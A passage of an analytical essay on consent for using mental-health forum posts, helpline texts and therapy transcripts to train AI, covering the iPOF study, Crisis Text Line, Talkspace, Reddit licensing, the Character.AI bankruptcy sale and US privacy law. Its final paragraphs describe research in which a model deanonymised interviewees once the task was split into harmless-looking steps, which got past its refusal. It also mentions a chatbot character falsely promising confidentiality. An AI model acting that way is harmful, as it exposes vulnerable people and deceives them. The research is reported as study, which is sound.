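Improving Peer Online Forums (iPOF), the project behind Lobban and colleagues' papers, took much more care. It worked with seven forums and gave each a bird's name to hide its identity. According to *iPOF* (Coole, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), the way the team obtained posts depended on the forum. On forums that anyone can read, it advertised the study, offered members the chance to withdraw and then copied the posts. Some other forums ask new members whether they will share data for research, but admit them either way. There, the team took posts only from members who had agreed. On closed forums that had never asked, it approached members individually.

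Lancaster University's *iPOF Forum Summaries* and the detailed summaries for each forum give the results:

| Forum | Main users | How the team got the posts | People in the dataset | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaffinch | Young people | Notice and a chance to withdraw | 1,655 | 147,903 |
| Starling | People in the UK with mental health difficulties | Notice and a chance to withdraw | 6,258 | 46,868 |
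| Dunnock | Children and young people | Choice at sign-up | 42,648 | 213,125 |
| Magpie (four forums) | Adult patients and relatives | Choice at sign-up | 7,517 | 99,527 |
| Robin | People affected by bipolar disorder | Individual request | 59 | 30,545 |
| Sparrow | Health service patients and relatives | Individual request | 45 | 376 |
| Jay | People over 16 in distress | No posts analysed | – | – |

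Jay is apparently the forum whose hosts refused to make research consent optional. More than a third of the roughly 538,000 posts in the table came from Chaffinch and Starling, where members could object but nobody asked them to agree. The notices drew no requests for removal and one comment, from a member who found the explanation reassuring. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a notice could reach only people who were still reading. Lancaster University's *Chaffinch Summary* shows that the posts went back to 2016, and the team put up the notice before copying them in March 2023.

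Asking users for consent at sign-up had very different effects on two forums. On Dunnock, 47 per cent of the data came from users who had not agreed, and the host removed it before sending the rest, according to Lancaster University's *Dunnock Summary*. On Magpie, only 1,167 posts, about 1 per cent, were excluded for lack of consent. Far more, 8,584, were missing because users had deleted them, according to the university's *Magpie Summary*. Dunnock's users are much younger, but the wording of the question or a pre-filled answer may matter as much as age. The project's entry in the ISRCTN study registry sets the minimum age for posts at 13. Ticking a box is a weak form of consent for a 13-year-old, though most forums don't offer even that choice.

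Asking people individually for consent lost the most posts. On Sparrow, 124 people agreed, but only 45 of them had ever posted, and 376 of 1,658 posts remained. The loss also varied by forum. Lancaster University's *Sparrow Summary* shows that the team kept 47 of 97 posts from the talking therapies forum, but only 20 of 378 from the one for relatives of children with anxiety or depression. A model trained on the remaining posts would learn very little from those relatives.

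Robin kept far more posts, but they came from 59 people who had written about 518 each. Lancaster University's *Robin Summary* lists "squeaky" among the forum's most distinctive words because one prolific member often wrote about a pet of that name. This imbalance is harmless in a word count, but in a training set it could give a few talkative members a large influence on how a model addresses everyone with bipolar disorder. Consent requests like these also miss people who have left, whether they recovered or the forum failed them, and people too unwell to deal with a consent form.

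The loss is worse for anyone training a model, because fine-tuning needs both a message and a reply. If 53 per cent of posts are available, as on Dunnock, and people decide independently, both are available for 28 per cent of exchanges (0.53 × 0.53). The 42,503 examples that Kim and colleagues used would then shrink to about 11,900. At 4.8 per cent, the rate of agreement that Lobban and colleagues got by email, about 98 would remain. A preference pair with replies from two members depends on three people's decisions, so even at 53 per cent only 15 per cent of pairs would be available. People who often answer others may be more willing to agree, which would make the real loss smaller.

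These figures support asking for consent early more than not asking at all. Dunnock still supplied 213,125 posts from young people who could have refused without losing their accounts. That is probably enough for a fine-tuning set as large as Kim and colleagues', even after discarding replies to missing posts. The very small datasets came from going back to members for consent afterwards.

The project used even less for its main findings. Lobban and colleagues randomly selected 120 posts from each of two forums where members could choose individually, including only posts that had more than 30 words and contained the phrase "thank you for". They acknowledge that this favours good experiences. The 240 posts were enough to look for signs that their theory of how forums help was right, but not enough to fine-tune a useful model.

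No one may train a model on the rest of the data either. Lancaster University's *Improving Peer Online Forums (iPOF) Raw Forum Data* (2025) records that participants did not consent to use outside the study, and Lobban, in *README document for Improving Peer Online Forums (iPOF) Datasets*, asks that the analysed data stay closed. The team wanted to prevent what it calls function creep, in which researchers gradually use data for purposes beyond the one people approved. These restrictions protect only the team's copy. Anyone can still read the Chaffinch and Starling forums online, and a developer could copy them without posting a notice.

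### Working with survivors

Violence takes away a person's control over what happens to her, and a careless interview can do so again. Trauma-informed practice tries to avoid this by letting the survivor set the pace and limits of the conversation. Oral historians have developed this practice in some detail, and the Oral History Association's *Guidelines for Social Justice Oral History Work* (2022) describes good work as work that "moves at the speed of trust".

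Before an interview, the interviewer explains who is paying for the project, where the recording may end up and what could go wrong, in a language the survivor is comfortable with. She can refuse any question. If she mentions something she had meant to leave out, the interviewer reminds her that she can withhold that part, temporarily or for good. Afterwards she receives the recording and transcript, along with the interviewer's notes and the proposed index, since the notes or index may misrepresent what she meant. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), she can delete passages, correct mistakes, close the interview until a set date or withhold it permanently.

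The association also recommends "rolling consent", a term it credits to Amaka Okechukwu, a member of its task force. This means the archive asks the narrator for consent again when someone proposes a use that the first conversation did not cover. Training a language model would be such a use for almost any interview recorded before 2022.

Reusing an existing account can spare a survivor another interview in which she has to go through the events again. A letter asking for her consent may still bring them back unexpectedly, so she should be able to decide at the start how often, if at all, the holder of her testimony may contact her.

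Much of this carries over to building a dataset. Tellers can review and cut their accounts before training, so that the passages they remove never affect the model's weights. They can consent separately to retrieval, fine-tuning and sale to a company, and can ask for a delay of some years before their accounts are used. Just as interviewers can share their notes, developers could show tellers the labels attached to their accounts, such as "high risk", and any rewritten replies, like those Chandra and colleagues had GPT-4.1 produce. Developers rarely consider this, but the model learns from this material as well as from the transcript. The people who read and label the accounts also need support. iPOF offered its staff wellbeing plans and regular supervision with a clinical psychologist.

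Other parts do not carry over to a web form because they rely on an interviewer, who can notice that someone has gone quiet and suggest a break. The association also warns oral historians against making promises they cannot keep, because other people may use a published interview in many ways. A dataset builder who follows that advice will not offer tellers the right to withdraw their testimony from a finished model.

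### Asking properly, and what asking cannot settle

Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data*, want similar standards for the apps and online services that people turn to in distress. They start from a long history of not asking. Freud deliberately kept his patients ignorant of his scientific plans for their disclosures, because he thought they would not have spoken if they had known. The proposal borrows the idea of affirmative consent, in which a person has to earn a clear yes before acting. Consent should meet five criteria:

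- It is voluntary.
- It is informed.
- The person can reverse it.
- It is specific about which data the person shares.
- It is not burdensome, so that nobody has to accept sweeping terms to get help.

The woman's acceptance of Reddit's terms would fail most of these. She needed to write to somebody that night, and she had to accept the terms to post in the only place she could think of.

Pendse and colleagues' most original suggestion, a digital psychiatric advance directive, addresses that problem of timing. A psychiatric advance directive is a legal document in which someone who is well states how she wants to be treated in a future crisis. The digital version would be stored on her phone and would also record what data she is willing to share. A service would check it before collecting anything, and would collect nothing if she had no directive. She could decide while well to allow university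 research and rule out commercial models, so she would not have to make that choice during a crisis.

Nobody knows how well these directives would work. Pendse and colleagues present them as a starting point and say that researchers still have to find out what a standard directive should contain. They worry that repeated requests might discourage people from seeking help. They also expect that some underrepresented groups may withhold data because they distrust researchers, which would add to the gaps that iPOF found. Collecting nothing by default would leave out everyone who never writes a directive, which is probably most people.

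The proposal is weakest where people change their minds about how their data may be used. Pendse and colleagues suggest using smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to apply a change in someone's directive to data from her past use of services. This can work for stored text but not for a trained model. Another of their safeguards, federated learning, trains a model on users' own devices and sends only weights to a central computer. The model still learns from a person's words even though they never leave her device, so she still has to be asked for consent.

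Pendse and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an individual's record is hard to pick out while the overall patterns stay largely accurate. This helps protect each contributor from exposure, but the overall patterns can still be used to harm a group. A model can learn how suicidal people write from the minority who agree to take part. An insurer or employer could then use it to screen everyone who writes that way, including people who refused to take part and on whose behalf the volunteers could not consent.

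Pendse and colleagues recount how the 1840 US census counted people with mental illness by asking the head of each household. Doctors at the time noted that the census takers overcounted free Black people as insane, and supporters of slavery cited the figures as proof that slavery was good for mental health. That use would have been just as harmful if everyone counted had signed a consent form. Ethics review does little to prevent such harm, because the Common Rule tells boards not to treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. The Oral History Association takes a wider view of risk. It cites the Belfast Project, a set of interviews at Boston College about the Northern Ireland conflict that investigators obtained through the courts. The case also put people the narrators had known at risk, and the association concludes that "vulnerability is collective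 as much as it is individual".

One reply is that the harm comes from the screening, so the law should forbid the screening and leave the testimony unrestricted. This is partly right, and a ban would protect people who never posted. But it depends on lawmakers foreseeing the misuse and regulators detecting it, and a group that has already handed over its testimony has little left to bargain with.

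Another option, suggested by Pendse and colleagues, is for peer support groups to act like data co-operatives, deciding together whether to share their data, with whom and within what limits. They cite research in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which young users of mental health apps were keen to contribute data as long as they could govern its use. This is harder on r/SuicideWatch, where people come and go under invented names and most readers probably never post. Collective decisions may also divide members, as in the dispute over Canada's residential school records, where some survivors' wish for confidentiality conflicted with the wish to preserve a shared history.

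Some people who give testimony will object to any group veto over its use. A survivor who wants her account to train a model may resent other survivors for stopping her, especially if others have spoken for her all her life. Her objection is strong when she wants to publish her own story, but weaker when a developer wants thousands of stories to imitate a whole community. A group could reasonably refuse such a project, but it should not be able to offer the testimony of a member who has said no.

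## Helplines, therapy platforms and forums as holders

Support groups rarely get the chance to refuse, because the organisation that runs a service stores the messages and decides who else may have them. This power comes from its privacy policy and its terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account or send a first message. The organisation writes both documents, and users who dislike them can only go elsewhere.

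### What a user accepts

People who post on r/SuicideWatch still own their posts, but Reddit's user agreement gives the company a licence to use them. The licence is worldwide, free of charge and permanent. Users cannot revoke it, and Reddit can extend it to other companies. They can publish the same words elsewhere, but they can't stop Reddit from selling access to them.

A privacy policy lists the purposes for which the holder may use people's information. The list nearly always includes "to improve our services" or something similar, and the phrase has no obvious limit. It covers measuring how long people wait for a helpline and training software to recognise urgent messages, and a helpline could say it also covers fine-tuning a chatbot to answer them. But measuring waiting times uses nobody's words, while the chatbot draws on people's words in every later conversation, including those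 with another company's customers if the helpline licenses it out. The researchers who worked with Kooth did not rely on such a clause alone, and had the provider ask its users separately.

Holders usually reserve the right to change their terms and treat continued use as agreement, so a message written under a restrictive policy can later fall under a more permissive one. Many policies also allow users' information to pass to a new owner if the company merges, sells its business or goes bankrupt, so people who trusted one company have agreed, probably without noticing, to let another hold it.

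Services have decent reasons for broad terms. They can't negotiate with millions of users one at a time, and a helpline that made people study a data agreement before it replied would be failing at its job. Services also have to fix faults they did not foresee. These reasons apply to uses that stay inside the service and help the people who rely on it. They are much weaker for sending the messages elsewhere, because the holder can ask the person about that later, when they are no longer in crisis.

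### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer texts from people in distress, free and at any hour. Its software uses keywords to sort incoming messages by urgency. The charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, also founded Loris.ai, a for-profit spin-off, and for a time ran both. The charity owned a stake in Loris and gave it anonymised data from its conversations.

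Loris used the data in software it sold to help companies handle difficult conversations, such as those with angry customers. The technology site TechCrunch described the product as using "the learnings of Crisis Text Line", according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. Call centre workers who used the software may have been drawing on how volunteers helped people through crises like the one the woman on r/SuicideWatch described.

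In January 2022, the news site Politico found that people who texted the charity had to consent to Loris receiving their anonymised data before they could speak to a counsellor. Because they could not get help without sharing their data, their consent hardly met Pendse and colleagues' first criterion, that consent must be voluntary.

The charity replied that it had never hidden its relationship with Loris and that it shared no personally identifiable information. Both points may well have been true, but privacy experts told Politico that they doubted texters knew about the arrangement, and questioned whether such conversations can ever be fully anonymised. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, raised an objection that better anonymisation would not address. She accepted that the charity might use the data to help other people, but thought that a nonprofit crossed an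 ethical line when it commercialised what people had written "at their worst moments".

The need to fund a free service would have been a stronger defence, since a stake in a successful company might have paid for more counselling. Some texters would probably have been glad to help in that way. The charity could have asked them a few days after the conversation and used only the conversations of those who agreed. Only the charity could have refused Loris on the texters' behalf, but its ownership stake meant that it stood to gain if Loris did well, which gave it a reason not to ask. Volunteers also wrote half of every conversation, and they had given their time to a charity, not a software company.

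Criticism continued over the weekend after Politico's report. The following Monday, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission wrote to ask the charity to end the arrangement. His agency helps administer a different crisis line, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, so the letter added pressure but was not an order. That evening the charity announced that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and updated its terms. Bad publicity ended the sharing within days. No court had ruled against the charity, and its terms gave texters no way to stop the sharing themselves.

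The charity also asked Loris to delete the data it had already received. In the passage of the announcement that Popular Science quotes, the request covers data but does not mention software or training material that Loris had built from it. It is still unclear whether Loris kept any such products. A company can delete all the conversations and still sell a model trained on them or a course based on them. A holder that wants to be able to withdraw testimony therefore has to cover these products in the agreement before sharing any data.

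### Talkspace and its archive of therapy

Talkspace, an American company launched in 2012, replaced the weekly appointment with messages that a client and a licensed therapist can exchange at any time. Insurers, cities, school districts and universities have signed up, and by the end of 2025 about 200 million people were eligible to use it. Talkspace stores the session itself, whether the client typed it or recorded it as audio or video, while a therapist in an office might write only a few sentences afterward.

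Talkspace holds one of the largest collections of therapy records in existence. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reports that Jon Cohen, the chief executive, told an investment conference in 2025 that it held 8 billion words, 140 million messages and 6.2 million assessments. That is about 450 messages for every post-and-comment pair that Kim and colleagues collected from r/SuicideWatch. The assessments may be as useful to a developer as the messages. If they show which clients got better, they are a better guide to good replies than upvotes are.

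Cohen told investors in 2026 that the data had helped to train a chatbot, a "therapy companion" due later that year, and that he hoped insurers would eventually pay for it. A fine-tuned model called Tee followed in June. He argued that general chatbots were "never built to support mental health" and that a safe one has to recognise delusions and distorted thinking. Real exchanges between clients and trained therapists should be better training material for this than anything on an open forum. But therapists wrote half of those exchanges, and some who spoke to Proof News fear that companion chatbots could replace them. Cohen says that the technology extends clinicians' reach rather than replacing them.

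Clients had agreed to this in the sense that they had accepted Talkspace's privacy policy, which discloses that the company uses chat, audio and video to "develop new products". Residents of the European Union can opt out of some processing of their data. Americans cannot, though they can ask the company to delete their data. In the policy, Talkspace tells people who are uneasy about how it shares or uses information not to use the service. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that people on an app "just click it", whereas clinicians who provide therapy in person have a lot of training in informed consent.

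Talkspace's earlier assurances were too vague to be much help. In 2022, three US senators asked whether the company let others, such as Google and Facebook, use patients' data. Its chief legal officer replied that data about treatment was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". A client might have taken this to mean her own therapy, but the company could truthfully say that a chatbot offering therapeutic support to strangers also served a therapeutic purpose.

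New York City got firmer terms from Talkspace, which it had contracted to serve teenagers. The city acted after parents' advocates accused the company of passing teenagers' information to Facebook, Google and others through trackers on its website, and Talkspace agreed to amend its data collection policy with the city. A spokesman for the health department says the company may not use the data for anything except providing the services. This wording leaves some room for argument about what "providing" includes, but no individual client could have obtained it. The city could because it was paying for thousands of people. Employers and insurers have the same bargaining power and could ask platforms not to train on client data, or at least to ask each client about it separately.

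Clients may also need protection most from their own employer. Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job at the hospital group AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She used Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit, to talk about her marriage, her finances and her worries about finding work. She then brought a pregnancy discrimination claim. Her therapist agreed to testify for her, and AdventHealth's lawyers obtained a court order for her records, including everything she had typed. A federal judge ruled for AdventHealth, finding that her claim lacked sufficient support.

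Nobody trained a model on Kamrass's messages in order to use them against her. A court might also have ordered an ordinary therapist to hand over notes, but those would have been far shorter. Her therapist said she was shocked by how much information the lawyers had. Talkspace executives assure investors that the company anonymises its data and complies with HIPAA, the main American law on patient privacy. But anonymising a copy for training leaves the client's name on the original, and a company that regards its archive as an asset has a strong reason to keep the originals complete.

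Another company may soon control Talkspace's archive. In March 2026, Universal Health Services, an American healthcare company that runs 346 inpatient and 119 outpatient behavioural health facilities, announced that it would buy Talkspace for $835 million. Because it is buying the whole company, clients' contracts would remain with Talkspace, and nobody would need to transfer files or ask clients anything. A woman who wrote to her Talkspace therapist in 2018 could later become a patient in a hospital whose owner controls the transcript.

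Publicity is a less dependable remedy here than it was at Crisis Text Line, because criticising a holder can be expensive. In 2019, the psychologist Linda Michaels and several colleagues wrote to the American Psychological Association about Talkspace's practices, including its protection of patients' privacy. Talkspace sued them for libel within weeks. A court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds.

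### Reddit and its licences

Reddit openly sells access to testimony. In 2023 it began charging for large-scale use of its posts, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that it should not give their value away to some of the world's biggest companies. Google signed a licence early in 2024, which Reuters reported was worth about $60 million a year, and OpenAI announced an agreement that May. When Reddit filed for its stock market listing, it valued the data licences it had signed in January 2024 at a total of $203 million over two to three years.

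The woman licenses her post to Reddit by accepting the user agreement, and Reddit licenses it to the developer, which gets a continuing feed of posts and comments. She has no contract with the developer. If the developer ignored Reddit's rule against using deleted posts, Reddit could enforce or cancel the developer's licence, but she would probably have no claim under it and would be unlikely to learn of the breach. Reddit could also drop the rule when the licence came up for renewal, since her agreement with Reddit doesn't guarantee it.

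None of the money goes to the people who wrote the posts, and each person's share would be small. Reddit counted more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, so $203 million split equally among them would come to about 1.2 cents each. The 310,000 pairs that Kim and colleagues collected contain at most 620,000 texts, which would earn about $7,400 at that rate. A cent would mean nothing to the woman and might insult her, but a few thousand dollars could pay for some training for the volunteers who moderate a board like r/SuicideWatch. If posters are ever to share in the benefit, paying the board makes more sense than paying individuals.

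Moderators can set a board's rules, remove posts and ban members, but they cannot decide whether its posts are licensed. They can also forbid researchers to recruit on the board, although this does not stop anyone from copying posts without telling them. Closing the board used to be their strongest means of pressure. In June 2023, moderators made thousands of boards private to protest Reddit's new charges for API access, which were putting popular independent apps out of business. Reddit warned those who held out that it could replace them, and most boards reopened. Since 2024, moderators have needed Reddit's approval to make a public board private.

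Closing r/SuicideWatch would keep new posts from developers, but it is a poor option because it would also shut out people who find the board through a search engine in the middle of the night. Posters have a similar problem, because withholding their testimony means not asking for help or not answering someone who has asked.

A licence gives tellers some protection, because a developer who copies posts without permission has agreed to no rule about deletions and may keep a deleted post indefinitely. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had taken posts without a licence. A large company can afford such a case, but a small mental health charity could not. Enforcing licences serves both Reddit's commercial interest and the tellers' interest in having deletions respected, though these interests conflict when a stricter rule on deletions would make the licence worth less.

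### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters, some of which are presented as therapists or doctors. No peer, volunteer or clinician replies, so only the user gives testimony. Users have written to the characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company has stored these messages under its own terms. Having a program reply instead of a person does not change whose experience the messages describe or who can sell them.

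The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other mental health harms they attributed to its chatbots. The company told users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims. Disney had already offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. That licence does not include the app or users' chat histories, so the rest of the business needed another buyer.

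Two kinds of promise stood in the way of transferring users' data, and the characters themselves had made the plainer one. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, recounts that when consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it assured them that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". The character could have made this promise without anyone at the company deciding to make it, let alone keep it. The company's written privacy policy was more careful. It stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but permitted a transfer of users' information if the company was sold.

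American bankruptcy law gives great weight to the wording of a company's privacy policy. If the policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders when the company files for bankruptcy, the company can sell the information only in a way that fits the policy, or after a court has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. The ombudsman is an independent adviser who tells the judge how the sale would affect the people in the records. A company whose policy already allows transfers can argue that it needs neither the ombudsman nor this approval.

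Character.AI did argue that. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. It also pointed out that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had told users about a sale and how it had notified them of changes. These details matter because, if the test is the policy in force on the day of filing, a company that expects to go bankrupt can rewrite the promise first.

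*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The states kept pressing for one, and the court later ordered the appointment. The Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, welcomed the decision and said of children's messages to chatbots, "Those words were never meant to be sold" (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

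#### What the states wanted and what the contract contained

In October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai users' chats, including that the buyer honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The template contract that the company published on 5 November included none of the nine (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*), so any protection would have to come from the judge's order.

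On 14 November Character.AI named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the day before and had offered $10 million in cash. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two sides signed two days later. In it, Character.AI makes statements about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators, but these lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules afterwards. The contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move without further consent, protects the buyer from liability for earlier conversations and imposes no duties the buyer has not accepted.

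By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists the records for sale as the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, each linked to a profile and to data such as an internet address. The records also include risk scores that the company had given users it flagged. The attorneys general warned that a buyer could pass everything on to a related company or a new owner without telling anybody.

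Smalley quotes a more reassuring view from Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, who said that a buyer would be bound by the old policy and could change it only if users consented, though some might consent in return for an incentive. She also thought that users should at least have to opt in before their data moved. The attorneys general, however, read the proposed terms as freeing the buyer from the policy, and the contract that Rijo describes supports their reading. A court order could still hold the buyer to the policy.

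The bidder's identity caused a separate dispute. The contract named neither a parent company nor investors. Once the bidder's backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, the ombudsman and the US Trustee withdrew their objections to its role as opening bidder, and the judge approved it. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports this, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Withdrawing these objections did not settle what the bidder could do with the chats.

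#### The winning bid

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. The company announced on 2 December that the bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to less than $1.20 per US account for the app, brand, models and chats combined. A second firm, Immersive Holdings, can buy if the deal falls through.

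In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company insisted that it was not selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the app running, and the chats would move so that people could keep using their accounts. In a real concession, it added that no under-18s' accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. The table compares the states' position with what the company has announced or the parties signed before the auction.

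| Issue | What the states want | Position before the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s' accounts and chats | Leave them out of the sale | The company says it will leave them out |
| Adults' sensitive chats | Leave them out of the sale | Chat histories move with adults' accounts |
| Models trained on sensitive data | Leave them out of the sale | The company's AI models are part of the sale |
| Opt-outs and deletion requests | Make the buyer honour them | No commitment in the November contract; the company says the buyer will maintain its privacy standards |

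The assurance about minors is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of people's ages. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 has an adult account. Someone who wrote at 16 and has since turned 18 may also have an adult account that still contains the old conversations.

Models are a larger gap. In its training disclosure, which Jones cites, the company acknowledges that it uses people's interactions with the app to train its models. If those included minors' chats, the buyer could receive models trained on them without receiving the chats themselves. The attorneys general therefore asked the court to exclude models as well as records, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. According to their filings, Character.AI told the buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which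 consents applied. If so, the court could have the ombudsman examine those records before it approves the sale.

There are reasons to let the chats transfer with a sale. Many users want to keep their characters and histories, and wiping them would punish people who had done nothing wrong. A better price also leaves more for those the company owes, who may include families with claims against it. But neither reason requires transferring chats without consent. The iPOF project got few answers when forum hosts emailed their members. An app can ask more easily because its users have to log in. The company could ask each adult at the next login and transfer only the histories of those who said yes, keeping the others separate until those users returned or a deadline passed.

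Buyers also want such records from companies that don't run chat apps. Smalley reports that Google has offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wants to use to train models. That sale would not keep a service running for the people in the records. A failed helpline's messages could be sold through the same legal route, and the argument that users want to keep their accounts would be much weaker there.

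Judge Shannon has not ruled on the Character.AI sale. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. Until then, users can download their data or delete their accounts. Deleting an account should keep a person's chats out of the archive the buyer receives, but it will not remove them from a model already trained on them.

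## What privacy and copyright law lets tellers demand

Tellers also have rights that don't depend on a holder's terms. Those rights vary with where the teller lives and who received her words.

### If she lives in the United States

HIPAA protects most identifiable health information that a "covered entity" or its business associate holds or transmits, as HHS's *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (2021) explains. Covered entities are health insurers, firms that process claims, and clinicians and hospitals that bill electronically. A business associate is a company that handles patient information for one of them. Reddit is neither, so HIPAA does not cover what the woman posted on r/SuicideWatch, however much it reveals about her health.

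| Who receives her message | Does HIPAA apply? | What she can mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| r/SuicideWatch | No | Reddit's own promises, and a state privacy law if she has one |
| A free helpline that never bills insurers | Usually not | The helpline's promises and a few state laws |
| A therapist who bills her insurer | Yes | A right to see most of her record, and a say over most uses unrelated to her care |
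| A general chatbot | No | The company's promises and some state laws |

Protection can also end when a patient moves her own records. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, warned that sharing medical records with ChatGPT Health "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) points out that OpenAI's terms then govern the records, and that the company can change those terms.

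HIPAA stops protecting even a therapist's records once the holder de-identifies them, which doesn't require the patient's permission. Physicians Practice, a trade publication, describes two ways to do this. Under Expert Determination, a specialist must find that the risk of someone identifying the patient is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most places smaller than a state, and must not actually know of a way to identify the patient from what remains. An article on the legal site Mondaq explains that how much of a free-text passage the holder must redact depends on this knowledge requirement. For example, if the text mentions that the patient used to be president of a state university, the holder clearly knows that it could identify the patient.

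This matters more as therapists begin to record sessions. SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, offers an AI note taker and can keep de-identified session transcripts to improve its AI features, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). Retention is optional, and the company opted out everyone who had used the note taker before 16 June 2026. But it sent its message about the settings to therapists, so a client may depend on her therapist to tell her she has a choice.

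HIPAA gives special protection to psychotherapy notes, but the term covers only a therapist's own notes analysing a counselling conversation, kept apart from the main record. Most uses of these notes require the patient's written authorisation. One exception allows supervised trainees to learn from them, but the drafters meant human trainees. Messages a client typed are probably not psychotherapy notes, because the therapist did not write them and the platform stores them as part of the service. On a messaging platform such as Talkspace, these messages may therefore have less protection than the therapist's notes, even though they are the fullest account of the client's therapy.

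#### Broken promises and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover if they deceive people or treat them unfairly. In 2023 it ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, alleging that the company had promised privacy and then shared email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2024 the FTC took similar action against Cerebral, a telehealth company, and Monument, an alcohol treatment service.

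All three cases concerned advertising, not model training. In 2024, the FTC warned that a company may be breaking the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to train AI on data it already holds. That warning could help someone whose helpline app promised never to share her messages, but the woman on r/SuicideWatch would struggle to find a promise that Reddit had broken, because its licence is so broad. She also could not sue under the FTC's statute, which only the agency can enforce, and the agency's power over charities is limited.

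States have begun to fill the gap, mostly for conversations with chatbots:

- Utah's 2025 law forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots to sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type, with some exceptions. It does not clearly stop a supplier from training its own model on the conversations.
- Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. It also requires therapists to get written consent before they use AI in connection with a recorded or transcribed session.
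- California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It sets safety duties and does not restrict training.
- Another California law, also in force since January 2026, makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The woman might learn from it that a model used Reddit posts, but not whether it used hers.

Washington State's older My Health My Data Act goes further. It requires consent to collect health data beyond what a service needs, gives people a right to deletion and lets them sue. It also covers charities, so a texter in Seattle could use it against a helpline. But it exempts de-identified data and much of what people have lawfully made public, and a developer would argue that the second exemption covers her Reddit post.

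### Why a story can identify someone without a name

De-identification works best on records that keep names, dates and diagnoses in separate fields. In a narrative, the events themselves can identify the teller. Suppose the woman's post also mentions that she is a nurse, that she moved home that year to look after her father, and that the house then burned down. Safe Harbor would let the holder keep her state, which has 5 million adults in this invented example. If one adult in 100 is a nurse, 50,000 people fit. If one in 250 moved home to care for a parent that year, 200 remain. If one in 200 lost a house to fire, the expected number is one:

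5,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/250 × 1/200 = 1

The calculation assumes that the three facts are independent. They may be correlated, but even then, too few people would usually share all three to hide her. Her post contains no name, address or exact date. Leaving out the fire would make her harder to identify, but it might remove the reason she was in despair.

Until recently, identifying the person behind an anonymised account took hours of searching. Language models with web search have made this easy. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tested it on interviews with 125 scientists, part of a set of 1,250 anonymised interviews about people's work that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published in 2025. Twenty-four of the scientists' interviews mentioned a publication, and the researcher traced six of these to the specific work. That is a quarter of the interviews attempted and about 5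 per cent of all the scientists.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews. In one version of the test, the researchers had the model work out what public traces someone in the interviewee's occupation might leave, extract matching details from the transcript, and search for public work that fitted them, without ever asking it to identify anybody. The searches returned a named individual in 61 cases, though not necessarily the right one, and results varied between runs, particularly for people with common jobs. Still, the method shows that a model's refusal to unmask people is weak protection if someone can divide the task into harmless-looking steps.

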